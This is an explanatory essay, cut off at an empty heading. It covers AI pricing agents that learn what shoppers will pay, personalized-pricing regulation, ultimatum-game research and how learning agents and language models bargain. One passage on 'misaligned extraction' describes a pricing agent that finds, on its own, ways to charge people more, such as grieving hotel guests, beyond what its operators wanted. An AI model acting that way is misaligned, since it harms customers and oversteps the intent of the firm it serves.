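# AI agents that learn what people will pay, and how people and regulators respond

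## Willingness to pay, learned prices and the buyer's power to refuse

Companies have always had to guess what their customers would pay. Pricing software replaces part of that guess with estimates based on past sales, competitors' prices and sometimes what a company knows about the individual shopper. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, in which 28% said they used AI software for real-time price optimization. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) concedes in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that nobody knows well how many companies go further and fit the price to the individual. Another question is whether people will pay when a machine has learned the most that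 each of them would pay and charges that price.

Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a given person would still buy a given thing. This maximum may depend on how the seller set the price, as well as on the buyer and the thing. For example, someone who would pay $10 for a good on an ordinary shelf may turn it down at $9 after learning that a neighbour got it for $4. If the maximum does change in this way, a figure learned from shoppers who believed that everyone paid the same may not hold once they know that prices differ.

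### Three buyers

Suppose a seller with no costs has three possible buyers, who value a good at $10, $7 and $4. If the seller must charge a uniform price, meaning the same price for every buyer at the same place and time, the best choice is $7, which brings in $14 from two sales. A price of $10 would bring in $10 from one sale, and a price of $4 would bring in $12 from three. At $7, the $10 buyer is $3 better off and the $7 buyer breaks even. Consumer surplus, which is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over those who buy, is therefore $3. The $4 buyer goes without, although serving that person would have cost the seller nothing.

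Personalized pricing means setting a person's price from data about that person. With perfect data, the seller would sell to all three buyers, at $10, $7 and $4, and earn $21, leaving the buyers no surplus. Total gains from trade would rise by $4, and the seller would take all of that plus the $3 that the $10 buyer used to keep. The newly served buyer would be no better off, because they would pay $4 for something worth $4 to them.

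However, the closer a price comes to the most a buyer will pay, the less the buyer loses by refusing it. A buyer willing to pay $10 gives up $3 by refusing a price of $7, but only ten cents by refusing $9.90. At $10, the buyer loses nothing by walking away, while the seller loses the whole sale.

Real estimates of what buyers will pay fall between one price for all and a perfect price for each, and in that range the effect on buyers can vary widely. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) studied a monopolist who can sort buyers into groups and charge each group its most profitable price. They proved that the outcome has only three limits. The seller earns at least as much as from the best single price, buyers as a whole get at least zero, and the two together cannot exceed the total value of the good to everyone. Every split within those limits is possible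 under some grouping. With the three buyers' values, the seller gets at least $14 and the buyers together get between $0 and $7.

Groups need more than three people, so this example uses 300 buyers of each type. In the first grouping below, the seller puts all the $4 buyers in a group with 199 of the $7 buyers and 200 of the $10 buyers. The most profitable price is $4 for that group and $7 for everyone else. In the second grouping, the seller puts all the $4 and $10 buyers in a group with 128 of the $7 buyers. The most profitable price for that group is $10, and the remaining $7 buyers pay $7.

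| How the seller prices | Seller earns | Consumer surplus | Buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price of $7 | $4,200 | $900 | 600 |
| Perfect price for each person | $6,300 | $0 | 900 |
| Two groups, at $4 and $7 | $4,203 | $2,097 | 900 |
| Two groups, at $10 and $7 | $4,204 | $0 | 472 |

The two groupings differ by a dollar in profit. One more than doubles consumer surplus and serves everybody, while the other eliminates that surplus and excludes 128 people who would have bought at the uniform price. Economists call the welfare effect of personalized pricing ambiguous because it can be positive or negative depending on what the data let the seller distinguish, and only measurement can show which. The FTC reads the limited research so far as finding that profits tend to rise, some consumers gain while others lose, and consumers are less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated.

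Under the grouping that favours buyers, 200 of the 300 people who value the good at $10 pay $4 and the other 100 pay $7, purely because of how they were randomly sorted. Those who pay $7 could reasonably feel cheated, even though the scheme is generous to buyers as a whole. Bergemann and colleagues point out that their buyer-friendly groupings need this randomness, and that shoppers would therefore still have a reason to hide what they would pay.

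### Why two people see different prices

Suppose two neighbours open the same shop's app and find the same eggs at $4.20 and $4.60. One explanation is a price test, in which the seller shows different prices to randomly chosen buyers to learn how demand responds. Another is dynamic pricing, in which the seller changes the price for everyone as demand, supply or time changes, and the neighbours looked at different times. Airlines do this as departure approaches, and ride-hailing companies do it at rush hour. A third is personalized pricing, in which the shop charges one neighbour more because its data suggest that this neighbour will pay more.

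The neighbours cannot tell from the prices alone which explanation is right. Durbin and D'Innocenzio report much confusion about this, including social media posts falsely implying that Walmart's electronic shelf labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. The confusion matters because each practice gives people a different grievance. A random test treats people unequally without singling anyone out, a surge price charges more to everyone who needs the product when demand is high, and a personalized price rests on a judgement about one person. A seller can also use a random test to help personalize prices, by matching the results to what it knows about each participant and estimating each person's demand.

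State laws also define dynamic pricing inconsistently. New York's *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines it as "pricing that fluctuates dependent on conditions" and treats prices that an algorithm sets from personal data as one type. Maryland's 2026 law uses the term only for a price specific to one consumer and based on that consumer's personal data, with exceptions for differences in cost, supply and demand, according to the *Fiscal and Policy Note* (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, 2026). If a shop raises the price of cold water for everyone on a hot day, that is dynamic pricing in New York but not in Maryland.

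Durbin and D'Innocenzio note that some advocacy groups and regulators call personalized pricing "surveillance pricing". Novak (2026), in *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, treats the two terms as synonyms and the choice between them as political.

### How software finds a price

A learning agent is software that chooses actions, observes the results and adjusts its choices to raise a reward such as profit. A learning agent that sets prices never observes willingness to pay. In the standard model, described in *The Power of Two Choices in Dynamic Pricing* (Dai, Lin and Slivkins, 2026), customers arrive one after another, and the seller posts a price to each and sees only whether the customer buys.

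The agent can use many such answers to estimate an acceptance curve, which gives the probability that a buyer accepts each price. Economists writing about sales call it a demand curve. If *v* is a customer's willingness to pay, the curve is *D(p)* = Pr(*v* ≥ *p*), and the expected revenue from posting price *p* to one visitor is *p* × *D(p)*. When the three types of buyer are equally common, everyone accepts $4, two thirds accept $7 and one third accept $10. Expected revenue per visitor is then $4.00 at a price of $4, $4.67 at $7 and $3.33 at $10, so an agent that had the true curve would always post $7.

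The agent first has to learn the demand curve, which costs money. Suppose it tries each price on ten visitors, and by bad luck only five buy at $7. It estimates that charging $7 brings in $3.50 a visitor, compared with $4 a visitor at the lowest price, $4, which all ten paid. If the agent always picks the price with the highest estimate, it now moves to $4 and stays there. Every later visitor buys, so the agent sees no evidence of its mistake, and the seller loses 67 cents a visitor indefinitely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this problem to a 1974 paper by the economist Michael Rothschild.

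The solution is to keep exploring. The agent usually charges the price it currently estimates is best, but sometimes posts prices that look worse in order to learn about them. In one method, the agent posts random prices for a fixed opening period. It then fits a demand curve, sets the price that the curve implies is best, and refits the curve after every new sale. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that work this way. In another method, the agent adds a bonus to the estimated revenue of any price it has rarely tried, and shrinks the bonus each time it tries that price.

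Researchers measure the cost of learning as regret, which is the revenue the best single price would have earned from the start minus what the agent earned. For 10,000 customers, Rawat's benchmark is roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue, the square root of the number of customers. Dai and colleagues allow for demand curves of any shape, and their worst-case regret grows as the number of customers to the two-thirds power, or about 460 customers' worth. Both figures leave out constant factors. Under both rates, the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows, so a large platform can afford far more experimentation than a corner shop.

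Sellers can also learn faster by offering a choice. Suppose a seller offers the full product at $7.50 and a version half as valuable at $3. The $10 buyer takes the full product, the $7 buyer takes the half version and the $4 buyer leaves, so a single offer separates all three. Dai and colleagues proved that menus with just two options bring the worst-case cost of learning down to about the square-root rate, and that even infinitely long menus can't improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Ordinary subscription tiers can therefore reveal what customers are willing to pay, whether or not the customers notice.

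### What the agent does not observe

Online sellers can record more than sales and clicks. FTC staff found that pricing tools can track mouse movements on a page and the products shoppers leave in an online cart, as the Maryland Department of Legislative Services notes. These data cover behaviour only up to the moment of purchase. Buyers who think a price is unfair may complain, ask for a refund, warn friends or stop dealing with the seller, according to marketing research by Lan Xia and colleagues that the FTC quotes. A company may well have records of some of these reactions, but customer service usually keeps them, separately from the data that train the pricing agent.

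A pricing agent can learn from a refusal at the point of sale, but not the reason for it. Its log records the same refusal from a shopper who values the good at $4 and from one who would happily have paid $7 but resents the seller. Enough resentful refusals at $7 will lower the agent's estimate of demand at that price, and it will try another price without any representation of fairness. Later refusals, when a customer stops coming back, are harder for it to learn from. Suppose a buyer willing to pay $10 today would return twelve more times at $7, spending another $84. Charging $10 instead of $7 today earns an extra $3, so the seller loses on average if the higher price has more than a 1 in 28 chance of driving the customer away for good. An agent that maximizes revenue from the current sale will still charge $10 and record the sale as a success.

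The standard model draws each customer's value independently from one fixed distribution, so today's price cannot change tomorrow's demand. Rawat observes that a bad price may also harm the relationship with a real customer, and that the model leaves out such consequences by construction. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), by contrast, reviews models in which current prices affect customer retention or shift buyers' reference prices, which are the prices they consider normal and compare offers against. An agent can therefore account for customers who leave later, provided that someone builds those departures into its data and its reward.

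People have several reasons to refuse a price they could afford. A fairness norm is a shared expectation about which divisions or prices are acceptable; shoppers often compare a price with what similar customers paid. Spite is giving something up to leave another party worse off. It is the reverse of altruism, which CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines as willingness to bear a cost to benefit somebody else. Inequity aversion, a dislike of receiving less, or more, than the other party, can produce the same refusals without any wish to hurt. Reactance is the urge to resist when one's freedom of choice seems threatened, and *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, a psychology paper, adds that people may resist even when doing so is not in their interest.

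Misaligned extraction occurs when an agent takes value from people in ways that the person or firm it serves did not ask for or would not endorse. One of the FTC's examples of troubling practices is a hotel that charges a guest more because its data suggest that the guest is travelling to a funeral. If managers chose that policy, the software is doing what they asked, and the objection is to the managers. If they asked only for higher revenue and the agent found the pattern by itself, the extraction may be misaligned as well as harmful.

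Three questions therefore apply wherever software sets terms that people can refuse. The first is whether the agent learned an average demand curve, one person's limit, or something about that person's circumstances. The second is whether people refused by declining the offer, complaining, leaving quietly or pressing for a law. The third is whether the refusal lowered the number the agent was maximizing or did harm that the agent had no data on.

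## The ultimatum game: when people refuse low offers from people and machines

In the ultimatum game, one person, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. They play once and cannot haggle. Thaler (1988), in *Anomalies*, points out that any price a monopolist sets resembles an ultimatum.

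If both players want only money, and each knows this about the other, the responder will accept one cent because it is more than nothing. The proposer expects this and offers one cent, or even zero, since the responder would gain nothing by refusing. By the same reasoning, a shopper who values a good at $10 will buy it at $9.90.

### What people offer and refuse

*More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the economist Werner Güth began testing this prediction after a 1977 workshop gave him 1,000 German marks for experiments. The results appeared in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982). Twenty-one pairs of players who were new to the game divided sums of between 4 and 10 marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the main figures. Proposers offered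 37% on average, and the most common offer, made by seven of the 21, was half. A week later, when the players had experience, the average offer fell to 32%, still far above the selfish prediction, and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of those 21 offers.

Researchers have since run thousands of versions of the game. Güth and Kocher report that offers in the standard game average 40–50% of the sum and that responders almost always accept offers of that size. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and quickly approaches zero below 20%. A proposer who wants only money therefore does best by offering 40–50%.

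One objection is that refusing a few marks costs very little, so several experimenters raised the sums. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was raised to 200,000 rupiah, or three months' income for the players. The table shows the share of proposers who offered 40–50% of the sum, using figures that Fehr and Schmidt collected in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*.

| Country | Smaller sum | Offered 40–50% | Larger sum | Offered 40–50% |
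|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 66% | 200,000 rupiah | 57% |
| United States | $10 | 83% | $100 | 74% |
| Slovakia | 60 koruna | 75% | 1,500 koruna | 69% |

Most proposers still offered close to half when the sum was large, but the proportion dropped by six to nine percentage points in all three countries. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites several studies in which responders also became more willing to accept a low share as the sum grew. In one of these, *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues found that refusals approached zero at the highest stakes. People seem to refuse less often when refusing means giving up more money. Most shop purchases involve sums at the low end of that range.

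What people consider an insulting offer also depends on where they grew up. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, reports results from 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga, farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga refused almost nothing, even though most of their offers were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Groups that traded more in markets, and whose work required more cooperation, tended to offer more. Industrial countries also differ, though less. Fehr and Schmidt note that responders in Slovenia and the United States refused significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel. A seller who measured refusals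 in one place could therefore badly misjudge them in another.

### Putting a number on the dislike of being behind

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, both economists, gave inequity aversion a mathematical form in 1999. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the player's satisfaction is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

*a* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *b* measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. In the model, *b* is between zero and one and is never larger than *a*. For a purely selfish player, both are zero.

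To find the lowest offer a responder will accept, set the total to 1 and let the offer be a share *s* below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s* and so ends up ahead by 1 − 2*s*. Accepting is worth *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) to the responder. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is equal and worth zero. The responder therefore accepts when

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*) ≥ 0, which rearranges to *s* ≥ *a*/(1 + 2*a*).

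If a responder with *a* = 1 is offered $3 out of $10, the proposer ends up $4 ahead, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the responder refuses. An offer of $4 leaves the proposer $2 ahead, so accepting is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and the responder accepts. The responder refuses any offer below about $3.33. As *a* grows, this threshold rises towards half the sum but never reaches it, so nobody in the model refuses an equal split.

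Fehr and Schmidt illustrate this with a population of four types. For an offer at each threshold, the last two columns of the table give the chance that a random responder accepts and the share of the money a selfish proposer can expect to keep.

| Dislike of being behind (*a*) | Share of people | Lowest share accepted | Chance of acceptance at that offer | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
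| 0 | 30% | 0 (any positive offer) | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 | 60% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 | 100% | 0.56 |

The fourth column is an acceptance curve of the kind that pricing software estimates. A selfish proposer who knows this curve would offer one third of the money, which 90% of responders accept, and expect to keep 0.60 of the total on average. Raising the offer to 4/9 would win over the remaining 10% but slightly lower the proposer's expected share, to about 0.56. The proposer offers as much as a third without caring about fairness, because 70% of responders would refuse a token sum.

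Many real proposers offer more than a third. In the model, they do so because they dislike being ahead. In the same population, 30% of people have *b* = 0.25 and offer 4/9, while 40% have *b* = 0.6 and offer half.

Fehr and Schmidt chose these numbers to fit the ultimatum game, so their four types have to be tested on other games. The types predict behaviour well in a game where five responders compete for a single offer. A responder who refuses cannot stop another from accepting, so one person who doesn't mind being behind is enough to push the offer to zero. A random group of five contains such a person 83% of the time. When Güth and two colleagues ran this game in 1997, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth and last round. The model does worse in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give and the other has no say. It predicts that everyone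 will give either nothing or half, but in one experiment about 60% of people gave something in between.

### Why people refuse

Several motives could produce the same refusal threshold, and spite is the hardest to tell apart from inequity aversion. For an inequity-averse responder who is behind, the value of accepting can be written as (1 + *a*)*s* − *a*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the responder's share and *a* is how strongly they dislike being behind. A spiteful responder who cared nothing for equality, but disliked every dollar the proposer received with a weight of *a*/(1 + *a*), would rank low offers against refusal in exactly the same way, so no amount of data on refused low offers can separate the two motives. For example, an inequity-averse responder with *a* = 1 and a spiteful one with a weight of one half would both give up 50 cents to take a dollar away from the proposer.

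A player who dislikes inequality may give money away when ahead, but a spiteful player never does. About 80% of the players in one dictator experiment gave something, and Fehr and Schmidt count this against a rival theory by David Levine in which people are spiteful or altruistic to varying degrees. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, because the people who give in the dictator game may not be the ones who refuse offers in the ultimatum game.

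Another possibility is that responders are punishing the proposer for trying to take advantage of them. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 by having a random device make some of the offers. Fehr and Schmidt report that some responders refused unequal offers even from the device, which suggests that they minded the inequality itself. But responders demanded significantly more when a person had chosen the offer, so the proposer's intentions seem to matter too. Responders are also more forgiving when the rules force the proposer to be unfair, according to van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), in *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. However, two studies by Gary Bolton and colleagues found no sign that intentions mattered.

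Responders may also refuse low offers out of self-respect. Eric van Damme, who wrote the opening section of that article, draws on Adam Smith's view that people care ultimately about what they think of themselves, which depends on what they believe others think of them. On this account, someone who accepts one dollar out of ten agrees to be treated as a person worth a dollar. In 2009, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues ran an experiment that nearly isolates this motive. When a responder refused, only the responder lost money, and the proposer kept the full share. Refusing under these rules hurts nobody else and makes the outcome more unequal, so neither spite nor inequity aversion can explain it. Yet 30–40% of responders refused unfair offers, compared with 60–70% in the ordinary game. About the same proportion refused when the proposer would never find out. Anger could explain this result as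 well as self-respect could, but either way much of refusal does not depend on its effect on the proposer.

Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) replaced some of the human proposers with a computer, and responders accepted more of its low offers. Sanfey's team argued that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. But the computer also had no use for the money, so people may have accepted $2 from it either because nobody meant to slight them or because nobody else got the other $8. A simple comparison of human and computer proposers can't separate these explanations.

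### Whether people forgive a machine

Most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues review found, as Sanfey did, that people accept more unfair offers from machines than from other people, although one from 2013 found the opposite. In their own online experiment, 213 people responded to proposed splits of $10, with half the offers labelled as coming from an AI and half from another participant. The label made no significant difference, nor did it in a second experiment with more than 300 people. The researchers suggest that a grey silhouette of a human proposer may provoke less anger than an actor sitting across the table, as in one earlier study.

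Some newer work suggests that people are harsher on AI. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. It also cites another study, by Debarun Borthakur and colleagues, in which people refused an AI's low offers more often than a human's.

Niszczota and Antoniou studied norms rather than behaviour. They described a person who hands a decision about £10 to a language model, and asked how appropriate each decision would be. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed, not their own opinion. In the dictator game, 1,153 people in Britain rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they judged the model more harshly than a human for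 eight of the 11 possible splits, including every one that left the recipient with less than half.

The results were different in the ultimatum game, where 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer. For offers of half or less, it made no significant difference whether a person or a model had proposed the split. For offers above half, participants thought it more acceptable to refuse the model. The researchers suggest that people dislike seeing a machine give away the money of the person it acts for. Participants also had no significant objection to a model refusing offers on someone's behalf. People do disapprove when a machine gives too little, but they don't think this justifies extra punishment, perhaps because the punishment would fall on the person who delegated the decision.

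*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a March 2026 experiment at the University of Osaka that tested what happens when a person profits from the machine's offer. The 78 participants were split into three equal groups. Members of one group bargained with each other, and the other two groups bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each pair had up to three rounds to divide 100 points and took turns making offers. If they agreed in the second round, the player who had received the first offer kept only 40% of their agreed share. A player who refused a first offer of 40 points could therefore get at most 40 later, and only by claiming all 100.

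In one of the AI groups, the AI's points were worth nothing to anybody. In the other, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid the earnings of an AI that had bargained against someone else, so points that one participant left to the AI could become another participant's pay. The researchers told participants that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, but left them to infer that the points they left to the AI could go to someone else.

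| Bargaining partner | Average opening offer by humans | Humans' acceptance of opening offers below half |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 points | 85.3% |
| AI whose points benefit nobody | 38.2 points | 86.0% |
| AI whose points may go to a person | 38.3 points | 97.6% |

As responders, people treated the machine no more leniently than they treated a human, even though nobody gained from the machine's share. When another participant might gain from it, they accepted nearly every offer. As proposers, people offered the machine less than they offered a person, and the chance that someone else might benefit did not reliably change that. Fu and colleagues think the proposer's strong position as first mover may have left little room for generosity, while refusing an offer makes the harm to someone else more obvious.

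The experiment provides little evidence about very low offers, because the AI opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases. Each percentage also comes from only 26 people, who each made several decisions. The beneficiary was a fellow participant, whereas when a company's software quotes a price, the money goes to the company, and shoppers may not care about its shareholders.

The people in these experiments were mostly reacting to a single offer. Treiman and colleagues also told some participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and these participants refused more of the unfair offers. In the second experiment, people refused just as often when told that only strangers would meet the AI they had trained. Refusing $3 risked only 15 cents, because players were paid 5% of the outcome of one round. Still, the results mean that an acceptance curve can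 shift when people know that someone is measuring it. Shoppers who believe that each purchase teaches the software to charge more have a new reason not to buy.

### How far a shop price resembles a split of found money

A sale can be treated as an ultimatum game. If a buyer values a good at $10 and the seller has no costs, the two have $10 to divide, and a price of $7 leaves the buyer 30% of it. Suppose many such buyers had the four types' feelings about inequality and knew these figures. At $9.90, only the 30% who don't mind getting less than the seller would buy, and the seller would average $2.97 a visitor. The seller would earn the most at $6.67, where 90% would buy, for an average of $6 a visitor. Software that correctly learned that everyone valued the good at $10, and charged just under that, would therefore lose most of its sales.

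Real shoppers rarely know enough to react like this, because they see the price but not the seller's costs or profit. A second game in the 1982 study shows how much this information can matter. One player sorted coloured chips into two piles and the other chose a pile. The chips were worth different amounts to each player, so both had to calculate who was gaining what. Van Damme and colleagues recount that the assumption that players are selfish predicted the results of this game much better than those of the ultimatum game. They add that results also strayed less from the selfish prediction in older experiments where one player quoted a price and the other chose a quantity. People easily resent an unfair division when they can see it. A price usually hides the division, but learning that a neighbour paid less can reveal it.

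Ownership also affects how people share. In the basic game, players divide money the experimenter has just given them, and neither has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles in the 1980s, proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, and equal splits almost disappeared. Offers settled around a third, according to Güth and Kocher. Equal sharing also weakened when other experimenters gave the proposer's role to whoever scored better on a quiz. A shop has bought its stock and pays its staff, so customers may think it is entitled to more than half of the gains, though perhaps not all.

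Fehr and Schmidt expected fairness to matter less in most markets for goods than in labour markets. An underpaid worker can take the job and then slack off, but a shopper has no similar way to retaliate after a sale. They allowed exceptions such as playoff tickets, which teams often sell well below what fans would pay, possibly because they deal with the same fans every season. Their broader result is that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competing players can punish the other side by destroying some of the gains. A fan who turns down the last seat at a stadium punishes nobody, because the next person in the queue takes it. But if a company can sell unlimited subscriptions and quotes each customer a separate price, nobody replaces a customer who refuses, and the company loses that sale. In this respect, personalized pricing brings buyer and seller closer to the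 two-person ultimatum game.

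## Learning agents that make ultimatum offers

Human proposers have two reasons to offer close to half. They expect responders to reject low offers, and many dislike getting more than the other person. A learning agent that maximizes its own reward has only the first reason, so whether it makes fair offers depends on how responders react to unfair ones.

### Training a proposer on a simulated person

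An agent that learns by trial and error needs to make thousands of offers, and paying people to respond is slow and expensive. Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022), in *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, used a psychological model of a responder instead. The model compares each offer with what the responder expected, estimates from a random sample of outcomes whether the offer feels like a gain or a loss, and accepts if it feels like a gain. A bad mood raises loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and a good mood lowers it. A sad or angry simulated responder therefore refuses more low offers, as real people do in experiments.

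The proposer could offer any multiple of 10%, from nothing to the whole sum. It learned by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each of the 11 possible offers, the agent keeps a count of acceptances, *S*, and of refusals, *F*. Every round has three steps:

1. For each offer, the agent draws a random guess at the acceptance rate from a Beta(*S* + 1, *F* + 1) distribution, which is wide for offers it has rarely tried and narrow for offers it has tried often.
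2. It multiplies each guess by the value of what it would keep.
3. It makes the offer with the highest result and adds one to that offer's acceptances or refusals.

Suppose the responder has accepted nine out of ten offers of 50% and two out of ten offers of 30%. The agent's guesses of the chance of acceptance average 0.83 and 0.25, so its expected share is about 0.42 of the sum if it offers half and 0.18 if it offers 30%. It will usually offer half, but its random draws will occasionally lead it to try 30% again.

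Ten such proposers learned to offer 50% to a responder in a neutral mood, 60% to one in a bad mood and 40% to one in a good mood.

Nobandegani and colleagues describe this as learning about fairness, but the agent stores only 22 numbers, none of which represents fairness. It offers cheerful responders less because they accept lower offers. Someone who believed in equal splits would not do this. Each training run used only one mood, so the agent never had to work out how a responder felt.

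The same method would lead to a different offer in the previous section's population of four types, who refuse offers below 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 4/9 of the sum. The agent would settle on offering 40%, which 90% of people accept. It would keep 54% of the sum on average, more than with any other multiple of 10%.

### When the responder learns too

The simulated person's standards never changed, whereas Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, let both sides learn. Their proposer and responder divided 63 units and could not remember earlier rounds. The responder learned that it earned more by accepting any offer than by refusing, and the proposer's offers fell below 10. When the researchers instead programmed the responder to refuse anything under 40%, the proposer learned to offer 40%. When both sides learned and could remember the previous round, offers settled at 55 or 56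 out of 100. The researchers could not explain why the responder got more than half.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, studied when a learning responder will hold out for more. Two programs took turns as proposer and responder. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80%, and the responder could set any of these as its minimum. Both used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the present and future reward from each action in each situation. The situation here is what both players did in the previous round. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the action it took:

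new *Q* = (1 − learning rate) × old *Q* + learning rate × (reward now + discount factor × best *Q* in the next situation)

A high learning rate makes new results quickly override old ones in the program's estimates, and a high discount factor gives later rewards more weight. Equal splits became common only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

| Learning rate | Discount factor | What the programs learned |
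|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly equal splits, with some at 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Proposers offer 30% and responders accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | An unstable mix of equal and low offers |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept almost anything and proposers choose almost at random |

These responders refuse 30% because refusing can earn them more over time, not because they dislike inequality. Suppose the roles are fixed (which gave similar results) and a single refusal permanently raises the offer from 30% to 50%. The responder gives up 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 1.8 today, but with a factor of 0.1 they are worth only about 0.02. Refusing is worthwhile if the factor is above 0.6.

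The simulation by Zheng and colleagues shows that a patient responder can push a selfish proposer to an equal split when neither cares about fairness. They conclude that the pursuit of long-term reward is enough to explain human fairness, which goes too far because people also refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. The programs also needed about 60,000 rounds together before nearly every offer led to a deal, and no shopper deals with a shop that often.

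If refusals change offers, an AI that refuses unfair offers should do more for fairness than an AI that makes fair ones. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a mathematical model with 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, receivers demand at least 50% or at least 10%, and people tend to copy members of their own group who earn more. The researchers then added AI agents with fixed behaviour.

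AI proposers that always offered half gave human receivers no reason to demand more, because receivers who would have accepted 10% also got half. AI receivers that refused 10% made low offers less profitable, so human proposers began to abandon them. When people copied almost at random, one strict AI receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When people almost always copied the higher earner, it took about 58 strict receivers, and generous AI proposers had no effect. Niszczota and Antoniou note that a machine's refusal may carry no social meaning for people, but refusals in this model work without it, by reducing the proposer's earnings.

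### What language models have learned about the game

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents profiles based on real survey respondents and had them play the ultimatum game. In a single round, the agents offered an average of 41 out of 100, which is about what people offer. But descriptions of the human experiments are widely available online, so a model could offer 41 by reproducing its training data, without working out which offers would succeed.

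In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) separated the two explanations by changing the payoffs. In his version, a responder who refuses gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should therefore refuse every offer below 40 and accept every offer above 40, whatever people do in the ordinary game. He showed 12 models the same set of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

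Only one model put its threshold where the payoffs required, and it was the only one specially trained in reasoning. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. Another developed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, but put it where people usually do. All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the strongest models may well do better.

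Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found similar signs of recall in a game about contributing to a shared pot. People contribute less over the rounds, but the Qwen 2.5 models he tested kept their contributions flat or raised them. Guan's agents did change their behaviour during a game. When 300 pairs played ten rounds, average offers fell from 40.0 to 26.9. Refusals peaked at 19% in the seventh round, then dropped to about 2% by the end. Unlike the patient responders in the Q-learning study, these agents accepted worse offers at the end than at the start.

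*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the GPT, Qwen and Llama models it tested would also accept lower offers than human responders do, although DeepSeek would not. A company that trained a pricing agent on such models instead of real customers to save money would probably underestimate how often customers refuse.

Instructions also affect how agents bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several studies in which models refused low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximizers. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and ran 2,700 games, each with up to five rounds to divide $10. Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal. Greedy and selfless agents almost always chose strategies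 that suited their instructions, but the splits were less extreme than the researchers expected. They suspect that training on human preferences had moderated the models.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in a small Qwen model through its prompt or by altering its internal activations. Sadness and disgust made the model refuse more unfair offers, as they do in people. Without an induced emotion, its choices in gambles almost exactly matched those that maximize expected winnings. A language model's refusals therefore depend on its prompt as well as its training, so a seller can't assume that customers would refuse the same offers.

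### What the agent gains by recognizing people

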